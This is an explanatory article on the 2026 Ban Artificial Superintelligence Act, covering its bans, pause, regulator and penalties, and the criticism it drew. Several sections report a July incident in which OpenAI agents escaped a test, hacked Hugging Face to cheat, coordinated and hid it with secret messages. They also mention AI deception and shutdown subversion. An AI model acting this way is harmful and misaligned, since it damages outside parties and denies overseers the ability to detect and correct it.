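# The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: reception and prospects in Congress

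## What would the Act do, and how did it reach Congress?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, the usual name for AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. It would also halt the development of other advanced AI systems until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put the bill forward in September 2026. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and will lapse if it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

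Sanders, who is 85, is an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats and has twice run for president. Casar is a Democrat from Texas and chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left wing of the party in Congress. Sanders had already introduced two AI bills that year: the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, and in June a bill for a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The new bill targets the technology itself. In *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, a report for the news site Axios, Walker (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to ask for an outright ban on superintelligence.

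### The events the sponsors cited

Sanders and Casar based their case for the Act on a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. They discussed one at greatest length, which became public in July 2026. More than a thousand AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assignment. Walker reported that the agents coordinated with one another and tried to hide their cheating. The sponsors said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

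In the press release announcing the Act, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office added that two of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic and Meta, had acknowledged cases of their own AI hacking into other companies' systems. The OpenAI episode is decent evidence for part of what the sponsors want, because agents broke the restrictions on them, outsiders were harmed, and the company responsible was slow to notice. But the agents belonged to the present generation of AI, so the episode supports the pause and the new regulator more directly than a permanent ban on something more capable. The case for the ban also depends on assuming that developers who cannot control today's systems will do worse with stronger ones. Sanders made that assumption openly, arguing that if the companies' own leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible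 to let them make the products more advanced.

The release also described a different kind of danger, in which AI works as designed and stays under human control, but someone uses it to do harm. Scientists had recently used AI to create new viruses, and the sponsors inferred that others could use it to build biological weapons that might kill tens of millions of people. The Act tries to cover both dangers with the same prohibitions, which partly explains why its reach is so wide.

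The sponsors also presented the Act as a way to hold three AI companies to their own pledges. According to Sanders's office, Meta pledged in 2025 to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology outpaced their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up its pledge. But all three pledges were conditional, and each company judged for itself whether its condition had been met. The dispute is therefore less about whether a company broke its pledge than about who decides when the pledge applies. When the bill's text was released, Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a firm's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry."

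### From announcement to bill

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, announced the Act on 3 September 2026. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, the same day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the Act would forbid superintelligence, the next step beyond a product that had just gone on sale.

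Sanders and Casar published only a press release and a single page of bullet points that day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They called the legislation "forthcoming", and Walker noted that the full text was not out. Several outlets missed this and reported that the bill had already been introduced. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Sanders introduced legislation that Thursday, Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* described the Act as "Introduced today", and MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, gave 3 September as the date of introduction.

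Nobody had introduced the Act yet. A senator introduces a bill by submitting its text to the Senate, which gives it a number and refers it to a committee, and a representative follows the same steps separately in the House. The mistake matters because many of the best-known reactions to the Act date from the three weeks when only the page of bullet points was available.

That page defined superintelligence more broadly than the eventual text does. It included systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any that someone could easily modify to do so, while the text covers systems that exceed human performance in most tasks. The page also did not mention company charters, development plans or a computing threshold for the pause, all of which the full proposal added. A critic who called the Act vague on 10 September was right about the document then in circulation,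 but one who makes the same complaint in October has to base it on the full text.

On the day of the announcement, two other House members, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, a much milder bill than Sanders and Casar's. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, pointed out that the guidelines would be voluntary.

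Sanders looked for allies before releasing the text. In mid-September he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference that also drew the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and he hosted a briefing with AI experts for his fellow senators. The sponsors released the text on Wednesday 23 September and gave it first to the Associated Press. Its reporter Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress but showed how progressives meant to approach AI before the November midterm elections and the 2028 presidential race.

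The day before Sanders and Casar proposed the ban, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever won superintelligence would win outright. China's president, Xi Jinping, was on a state visit to Washington that week. On a call with reporters, Sanders said it was "fairly insane" that the industry did not know where its technology might go next (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). He also warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and of damage to democratic institutions and the financial system.

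Roll Call still described the proposal that afternoon as "as-yet unnumbered". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, dates the introduction to September and quotes the text under its Senate number, so the bill was formally filed on the 23rd or within the following week. The launch coverage from Roll Call and the Associated Press names no sponsor besides Sanders and Casar.

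### What the Act would forbid

The Act contains a permanent prohibition and a temporary one, and much of the early commentary ran them together.

The permanent prohibition covers artificial superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in the Next Web article *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system meets the definition if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system with that destructive ability could therefore be banned even if it did not outperform humans in most domains or tasks.

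The Act would also ban any system that displays even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason reported that no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, internally or externally.

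The word "fund" extends the ban to investors and parent companies. "Internally" covers an AI company that keeps its strongest model off the market but uses it to build the next one, which would otherwise be an easy way around the law. "Possess" is the most demanding term, because it applies to anyone who holds an existing system, even if they never switch it on again. A law against development alone would not cover systems that already exist.

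The documents of 3 September were inconsistent about systems with dangerous abilities. In the press release, the sponsors proposed to ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The one-page summary lists that ability only among the things that the new agency would monitor and have removed. A company that read only the summary might have expected an order to repair its model, but under the bill's text, merely having the model would be an offence.

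The temporary prohibition, or pause, applies to "advanced AI systems", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more computational operations. Casar stressed that it would not stop all AI, and spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring.

According to Stan, the pause would begin immediately and end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would have no fixed end date. Both conditions depend on the executive branch, and on Congress for funding. A president who disliked the Act could leave posts empty or delay the rules, but this would prolong the halt on development. An administration opposed to regulation might therefore staff the department quickly and write weak rules, which would also end the pause unless the courts found that they fell short of the Act's requirements. The sponsors seem to have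 been thinking mainly of a government that wanted the law to work.

The sponsors gave the regulator the job of establishing the safety rules, although MeriTalk described the pause as lasting until Congress had established them. Under the Act as proposed, the department could end the pause without another vote. If lifting it took a second act of Congress, the pause could last as long as the two chambers disagreed.

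The permanent ban would remain in force after the pause ended. Companies could then resume building large models under the new rules, but only models that showed none of the six traits.

### The department and its powers

The Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a cabinet-level body. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board, made up of AI experts, would give it independent scientific and technical advice. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the department would monitor the most capable AI systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their lifecycle, and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

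A permanent ban needs a provision like the last of these, because fining someone who builds a forbidden system leaves the system in existence. The second task is harder to carry out. It assumes that engineers can remove a dangerous ability from a trained model and check that it is gone. Where they can't, the department would have to tolerate the model or order its destruction.

A company that wanted to build an advanced system after the pause would go through roughly the following process. It would need a charter from the department, which Stan says would be required of any company that builds or sells advanced AI. It would submit a development plan before starting on a system, and the department would monitor the system during development. The company would then need final approval before releasing it to the public. Roll Call reported that the department's rules would have to require both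 the plan and the approval, so the department rather than Congress would set the details of each.

The closest familiar comparison is with medicines. An American drug company must file with the Food and Drug Administration before it tests a new compound on people, and must win the agency's approval before it sells it. Casar said that cutting-edge AI was less regulated than the average food truck. The Act applies at an earlier stage than most licensing schemes. A rule that covered only release would let a company build whatever it liked and argue afterwards, whereas the requirement for a plan involves the government before training starts. That makes sense if a system can do harm inside the laboratory, as the sponsors believe, and the July incident did happen during a test.

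### The penalties

Anyone who broke the prohibitions or tried to get around them could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors likened this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti wrote that sentences of that length would apply "in some cases", so lesser violations would presumably bring lighter penalties.

According to Reason, the Act's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American criminal law generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A prosecutor would have to show only that an executive knew a system might well end up with one of the six traits and continued, not that the executive set out to build such a system. AI developers often learn what a model can do by testing it after it is built, and several have said publicly that they do not fully understand their own systems.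 Sanders quotes such admissions as a reason for the law, and prosecutors could also use them as evidence that a defendant knew of the risk.

Companies would face what the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, call the "corporate death penalty". The summary doesn't define the phrase, which usually means dissolving a company, or ending its right to operate, as a punishment. The charter requirement suggests how it might work: if a company needs a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, the government can end that part of its business by revoking the charter. That would probably be fatal for a firm like OpenAI or Anthropic, which does little else. Losing an AI charter would be a heavy blow to Google or Meta, but their enormous other businesses could survive it. Dissolving them would end search engines and social networks that billions of people use. A court would be far more willing to revoke their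 charters than to dissolve them, and the threat of dissolution would not deter them much if no court would order it.

### The duty to seek agreements abroad

Because a ban in one country would not stop anyone building superintelligence in another, the Act would make it US policy to prevent its development anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department to pursue the agreements. Sanders urged Trump to take the matter up with Xi, and cited the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can reach such agreements.

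The duty is to pursue agreements, and Congress cannot guarantee that other governments would sign them. The ban and the pause would bind American companies from the start, even without an agreement and whatever China did. On the day the text came out, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory pause at home without a matching international agreement. The sponsors still did not make the pause conditional on one.

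## Would the Act outlaw AI that is already in use?

If the Act bound American companies from its first day, some might immediately be in breach of it. Del Schlangen made this case in Reason on 19 November 2026, arguing that the bill outlaws today's models as its own sponsors describe them. The text had come out eight weeks earlier, so Schlangen was criticizing the bill itself rather than the bullet points of 3 September. The argument is probably right, although the best evidence for it comes from a trait that the article mentions only in passing.

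### From "match" to "exceed"

In their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar counted a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" people at a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Under the bill, a system must do better than people at most tasks to count as superintelligent, so one that only equals them no longer qualifies. Neither Stan nor Cappelletti mentions easy modification in describing the bill.

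The change matters for a product like Astra, which OpenAI's president thought might already equal human reasoning. If he was right, a law with the summary's wording would have banned Astra, while the bill's first test does not cover it. The summary's clause on modification would also have covered weaker models that someone could raise to human level, for example with better tools, and a developer can't easily know in advance which models those are. The sponsors may not have settled the point. A statement from Sanders's office that Gizmodo quoted on 3 September described systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is closer to the later bill than to the summary published the same day.

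The second half of the definition also changed. The summary covered systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". An official could have applied the loose word "undermining" to a program that writes persuasive propaganda. In Stan's and Cappelletti's accounts of the bill, the test is the ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, with no mention of the government.

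Even under the bill's definition, a court or regulator would have to decide what counts as a task, how many tasks make "most", and which humans set the standard, since a model can beat the average adult at many tasks and still lose to a specialist at each of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a draft treaty to postpone the technology, uses a narrower definition, AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under that wording, a system that failed to surpass humans at just one task would fall outside the ban. The bill's use of "most" avoids that problem.

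A prosecutor could argue that a current model meets this definition, but would have little need to, because the Act's list of precursor characteristics is much easier to satisfy.

### One trait is enough

The Act defines a superintelligence precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason and Roll Call between them identify five:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
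- the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift", or give real help with, the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The sixth could plausibly be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors called dangerous on 3 September, but neither outlet lists it.

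Any one of six traits is enough to make a system illegal, and some of them are ordinary. A model that bluffs well in a card game has the capacity to deceive humans, and a coding agent that rewrites its own settings is arguably modifying its own functions. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists the ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign, which sounds much milder than a ban.

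Congress has banned products by their features before. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 outlawed semi-automatic rifles that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five listed features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Owners could keep the rifles they already had, and gunmakers soon sold near-identical ones without the features. The Act is stricter, since one trait is enough and possession is an offence. Its traits are also harder to detect than a rifle's features, because a laboratory has to test a model to find out what it can do and may miss something that a user discovers after release.

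### Testing the case in Reason

Schlangen's first criticism is that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. The phrase means AI that designs and builds better AI, which does the same in turn. This is a fairly weak criticism of the Act, because the prohibition doesn't depend on the phrase. A prosecutor would use the trait about automating or accelerating research, which describes much the same thing in plainer words. The missing definition matters more for the narrower bill against recursive self-improvement that Casar wants in the next Congress. When asked on the podcast *Machine Gods* how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Act.

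Schlangen also objects to the words "could lead to". If the six traits are the whole list, these words only explain why the traits are there and add nothing to the offence. But the ban could cover almost any improvement, such as a longer memory or better arithmetic, if the traits are only examples. Schlangen describes the prohibition as covering the listed traits, which favours the narrower reading. The wider reading would probably fail in court. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that applied to crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because people could not tell which crimes it covered. Judges who wanted to save the Act would therefore have good reason to limit the ban to the six traits.

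The argument rests mainly on the press release that accompanied the text, in which the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Both abilities are on the list. Schlangen allows that people could debate whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but replies that "automate" does not need that qualifier.

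The Act refers to automating "the process of artificial intelligence research and development", and automating part of that process is very different from automating all of it.

If a system needs to do only part of AI research and development to have this trait, the trait is already common. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that leading companies had started using their own systems to speed up research and development, with each generation helping to build the next. Walsh (2026), in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*, said that AI had reportedly written 80% of the code behind Anthropic's Claude. But this broad reading would also cover an ordinary program that runs experiments overnight, which Congress probably would not mean to ban.

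If the Act means the whole process, it probably does not cover current models. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Anthropic said in August that Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. A defence lawyer would argue that "soon" means Claude cannot do so yet. The sponsors' press release would not settle the matter, because courts interpret the enacted text and give little weight to how the sponsors promoted it.

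The hacking trait can't be disputed in the same way. In July OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into another company's computers, clearly showing the ability. They may also have shown the capacity to deceive, since they hid their cheating and, as Walker reported, admitted to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Because the rule requires only one trait, this well-documented episode supports Schlangen's conclusion more strongly than the argument about automated research does.

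OpenAI's best defence would rest on the word "displays". The public version of a model has safeguards, and a company could argue that a model which refuses to hack does not display the ability. That argument might protect the product but would not obviously protect the company, which trains the model before adding the safeguards and usually keeps a copy without them for testing. The Act covers development, possession and internal deployment, so the unguarded copy would be enough to bring the company under the ban.

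### What METR's estimate adds

Schlangen supports the point about accelerated research with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

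AI may have contributed less to Anthropic's progress than the doubling in pace suggests. If the earlier pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then the pace without AI would be between 1 and 1.5. AI would therefore have multiplied Anthropic's progress by a factor between about 1.3 and 2. A factor of 2 seems to fit the word "greatly", but lawyers could dispute whether 1.3 does.

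The figure is also hard to use against any particular model, because METR estimated the pace of a whole company, whose staff choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers, whereas the Act's test is what a system has the capacity to do. Success is also easiest to check on well-specified tasks, and much of research is working out which task is worth specifying. The public cannot examine the estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

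So the estimate is decent evidence that AI accelerates AI research at one leading company and weak evidence that any system automates it.

### Prison for a risk of a risk

The last step in Schlangen's argument concerns the criminal penalties for reckless violations. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, a person is reckless only if the risk they ignore is "unjustifiable" as well as substantial. So a laboratory that tested a model thoroughly, found nothing and turned out to be wrong would have a reasonable defence.

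The standard becomes severe when combined with the list of traits. Suppose a company's engineers think there is a one-in-five chance that their next model will be able to break into protected computers. They train it anyway, and it can. They have not built a superintelligence or harmed anybody, and they may have expected the model to lack this ability. But on Schlangen's reading, they could go to prison for disregarding the risk of producing a trait that could in turn lead to superintelligence.

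The sponsors' comparison with nuclear weapons fails on this point, because the main federal prohibition on private atomic weapons applies to people who "knowingly" take part in developing or possessing one. Someone is unlikely to build an atomic bomb unknowingly, but developers do find unexpected abilities in AI models, so a lower standard of guilt would expose many more people to prosecution.

### What 10^25 operations means

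The scope of the pause is much easier to determine than that of the ban, because it depends on a threshold of 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) computational operations in training.

A common rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train a language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

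6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations,

which puts it just over the line. In practice one of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard equipment of a few years ago, manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand of them would finish the job in about 29 days. That is far beyond a hobbyist or most universities, and routine for a large AI company.

The same formula sorts some real models, using the figures their developers published:

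| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations | At or above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, 2025) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |

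DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, which let it compete with much more expensive models at a third of the threshold. Each year, developers learn to build capable systems with less computation, which keeps more of them under a fixed threshold, but companies also spend more, which pushes more systems over it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10^25, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The count must be much higher now, since the leading companies have all released new generations since then.

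The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure but lets developers keep building. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer can also contest the presumption for its model. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the developer would have to stop building until the new department was ready.

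According to CongressDocket, an unofficial tracker, another bill in the same Congress (S. 2938) defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Act's threshold. It also allows a different definition if Congress approves a rule from the Secretary of Energy. Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below the 10^26 threshold. The Act's lower threshold covers models that were at the frontier in 2023 and are now some way behind it.

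### Is catching today's models the point?

Casar responds to the charge of overreach by saying the bill would not pause all AI. The threshold supports his claim, because most AI in use, from spam filters to programs that read X-rays, needs far fewer than 10^25 operations.

But this addresses the pause, whereas Schlangen objects to the permanent ban. Reason describes the rule on precursor traits without mentioning a minimum amount of computation. If there is none, a model could be too small for the pause and still be permanently banned. Evo 2 shows how this might happen in medicine, the field Casar is most hopeful about. Researchers value this model of DNA because it can help design new biological sequences. To make it safer, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Under such a rule, a laboratory could be shut down over whether the model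 would still "uplift" the design of a biological weapon, regardless of the model's size.

A supporter could accept Schlangen's conclusion. If the danger lies in systems that hack, deceive and speed up the building of their successors, a law that left existing ones alone would not address it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argued that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late, so anyone who wants a ban needs it to apply at some earlier point.

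Supporters also have a reply to the charge of vagueness. *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a Resistbot petition dating from 10 September, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the argument that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The petition predates the Act's text, so the reply concerns the definition of superintelligence and not the six traits. It applies to the traits reasonably well where a regulator interprets them and a company can ask in advance whether its system is covered, but badly where a 20-year sentence is at stake, because a defendant needs to have known beforehand what was prohibited.

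The harder problem for supporters is that the broad reading conflicts with the rest of the bill. The Act would have companies obtain charters, submit development plans and seek approval for advanced systems once the pause ends. If nearly every frontier model has a forbidden trait, the new department would have almost nothing to approve. Courts try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect, and a company would press that argument hard. Casar's assurances also suggest that advanced AI would continue under supervision.

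The sponsors could fix much of this without giving up the ban. They could limit the research trait to systems that automate substantially all of the process, and apply the traits only to systems above a minimum amount of computation. For existing models, they could give developers a deadline to remove a forbidden ability before possession became a crime. Without that deadline, a company that reported such an ability to the department would be admitting to a crime.

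## Why do conservatives and libertarians object?

Reason criticizes what the bill's wording covers, and better drafting would answer much of that criticism. It would do little to satisfy most other critics on the right, who object to giving the federal government this much power over a technology. Most of them published before the sponsors released the bill's text.

### Putting Washington in charge

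In *Bern notice*, Haskins (2026) objected to the Act on grounds of state power. The column appeared in The Blaze, the conservative outlet founded by the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Justin Haskins has long worked at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and has written several books with Beck, including *The Great Reset* (2022) and *Dark Future* (2023), which warns about AI and other new technologies. His column came out on 18 September, five days before the bill's text, so he was judging the announcement and its page of bullet points.

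The sponsors want to prevent AI that outthinks humans or could threaten humanity. Haskins grants that the dangers are serious but objects to the remedy, arguing that a freeze on advanced development, a cabinet-level regulator and 20-year sentences would together put "Washington in charge of tomorrow". Haskins also doubts that Washington is capable of overseeing frontier AI, because that would be harder than running a railroad or a postal network.

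Conservative readers would already be familiar with the comparison to Amtrak and the Postal Service. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, has never made an annual profit since it began running trains in 1971, and the Postal Service lost $9.5 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. By this reasoning, a government that struggles to run trains and deliver mail would presumably do worse with a technology that its own developers don't fully understand.

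But the government runs the railroad and the post, whereas the new department would not build or sell AI. It would license other people's work, which makes it more like the safety regulators, whose record is mixed. Under the Federal Aviation Administration, American airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major crash. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand had a lot to do with that, but incentives inside such an agency also matter, because officials get blamed for approving something dangerous but usually not for rejecting something useful. The sponsors want superintelligence rejected anyway, so the harm from excessive caution would fall on the ordinary advanced systems that Casar says he wants to keep.

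The Blaze also filed the column under "politicization", which is a stronger objection to the Act than competence. The Act's text, which appeared five days later, strengthened that objection by adding company charters. The president would choose the secretary who ran the department, and if the Act passed now, that president would be Trump. A secretary who could withhold or revoke charters could pressure companies whose chatbots answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people, and the companies might adjust those answers even without a threat. Progressives have as much reason to worry about this as readers of The Blaze do.

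The best reply is that the executive branch already has such power, with fewer limits. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the Commerce Department had used export-control authorities to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. A law with published criteria would at least give a company something to argue about in court. But the sponsors would keep export controls and add the Act's department, so although the danger already exists, the Act might make it worse.

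Doubts about the government's competence apply to any federal AI regulator. The worry about political abuse depends on how much power the regulator has. It is a strong objection to a department that can close a company, but hardly applies to the voluntary guidelines in the Stop Rogue AI Act.

Some legal scholars go further and think legislatures should hold back altogether. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, defends "doing less". It argues that nobody can forecast technology well enough to write good rules for it in advance, and that early laws bring hidden harms, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It would instead have judges extend existing law case by case. The Act's computing threshold already catches models well behind the frontier, which illustrates the forecasting problem.

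Case-by-case law would suit the July break-in reasonably well, because Hugging Face is an identifiable victim with a measurable loss and could sue OpenAI. But courts act after the harm, and the sponsors are worried about harms that would leave nobody able to sue. The disagreement is therefore about how likely such a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it unlikely will reasonably prefer the courts, and will object for the same reason to any law that requires approval in advance.

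### Prison for "innovators"

On the afternoon of the announcement, the conservative site Townhall published *Socialists Sanders and Casar Want 20 Years in Prison for AI Innovators* (Charles, 2026). The word "innovators" makes the offence sound like inventing things. Townhall is more exact in its one-line description of the article, where it says the prison sentence is meant to stop the development of "dangerous artificial superintelligence", which is much narrower than AI innovation.

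The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), by Thomas Gallatin, followed on 9 September. Gallatin called the legislation "a recipe for economic and geopolitical disaster" and described it as a moratorium on all AI development, with an agency that could physically destroy "non-compliant tech systems". This overstates the proposal, even as described in the documents available at the time. In their press release, the sponsors proposed pausing "advanced AI development" and destroying only artificial superintelligence. Gallatin's geopolitical objection is that China would not honour an agreement. He also asks whether China is paying for Sanders's "fearmongering", but offers no evidence that it is.

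Gallatin also thinks that Sanders's position is confused, because Sanders complains both that AI is escaping the companies' control and that a few "oligarchs" have too much control over society. Both could be problems, since a company may have full authority over whether to build an AI system and still be unable to control what the system does. Gallatin concludes that Sanders's real quarrel is with capitalism. That may well be part of Sanders's motive, but people with no quarrel with capitalism fear the same technology.

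The rest of the objection depends on the column's last claim, in which Gallatin writes that an agency of "do-gooder" bureaucrats would be a bigger problem than "any realistic threat from the technology itself". Haskins accepts that the dangers are serious, so could not easily say this. If Gallatin is right, 20 years in prison is absurd, and so is any lesser penalty. But Gallatin asserts the point more than argues for it. The United States already imprisons people for making explosives or handling nuclear material without permission, and few conservatives describe those laws as attacks on innovators.

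Critics could make a better version of this complaint only after the bill's text was released. Its penalties for recklessness could send an engineer to prison even if they never tried to build a superintelligence. This objection would not apply to a federal regulator that relied on fines or prosecuted only people who knowingly broke the rules.

### Have the sponsors fallen for a sales pitch?

A day after the announcement, Bolt (2026) argued in the Townhall article *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* that the bill serves Big Tech's marketing. On this view, a senator's warning that a product might end the world is excellent publicity for a company that wants investors to believe in it.

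The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* raises a similar suspicion about Anthropic's warnings, though not about the Act. It asks why a startup would frighten the public about its own industry at a pivotal moment for the company, and compares this to Taco Bell launching a burrito by describing the damage it will do to customers' intestines. It answers that the alarm was an "op", meant to manipulate public opinion and bring about more government regulation and control.

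These are different theories, and neither fits the Act very well. If the companies warn of danger to sell their products, a law that makes the products illegal is a poor result for them. If they do it to get regulation, they presumably want rules they can accept, not a permanent ban on what they are trying to build. A company might still welcome a bill that has no chance of passing, since it would get publicity without the risk of prison sentences, but that reason would disappear if the bill's chances improved.

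People who distrust the companies can also want more regulation, as does Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) responds to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. He concluded that the industry should not police itself. Even if everything Bolt suspects about the companies' motives is true, it could be a reason either to ignore the companies or to take the decision away from them.

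Sanders is vulnerable to the marketing argument where his press release relies on the companies' leaders, who "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology". Executives with shares to sell have an incentive to exaggerate how powerful their products are. The sponsors' other evidence is harder to dismiss. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, investigators found that OpenAI's agents had sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages during the July episode, including one that read "We should obey collective". OpenAI might benefit from a reputation for building powerful AI, but it is hard to see how it would gain customers by breaking into another company and taking nearly two weeks to notice.

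To the extent that the argument works, it applies to any law that accepts the industry's predictions without checking them, but it is weaker against a regulator that tests the models itself.

### Would regulation protect the biggest companies?

Sanders returned to the subject on 2 December with a speech on the Senate floor. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) reported that he was building a political strategy around human survival and a ban on superintelligence. The same day, the conservative blog Legal Insurrection published *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation* (Chastain, 2026), which mocked the 13-minute speech as an old man yelling at clouds but also argued that the regulations Sanders wants "could strengthen the very tech monopolies" he opposes. Unlike the September critics, Chastain could have read the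 bill's text, but the article responds to the speech.

Conservatives were making this argument before the Act existed. Townhall's *Republicans Have an Ineptitude Problem* (April 2026) argued that the vague rules favoured by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are what the technology giants want, because only companies with "thousand-person legal budgets" can cope with them. If licences, lawyers and safety tests cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

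The big companies may also help write the rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, which attacks Amodei's proposals rather than the Act, compares this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. The closest AI equivalent of a generic drug is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Amodei had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and the Examiner considers this a restriction on open models that would benefit Anthropic.

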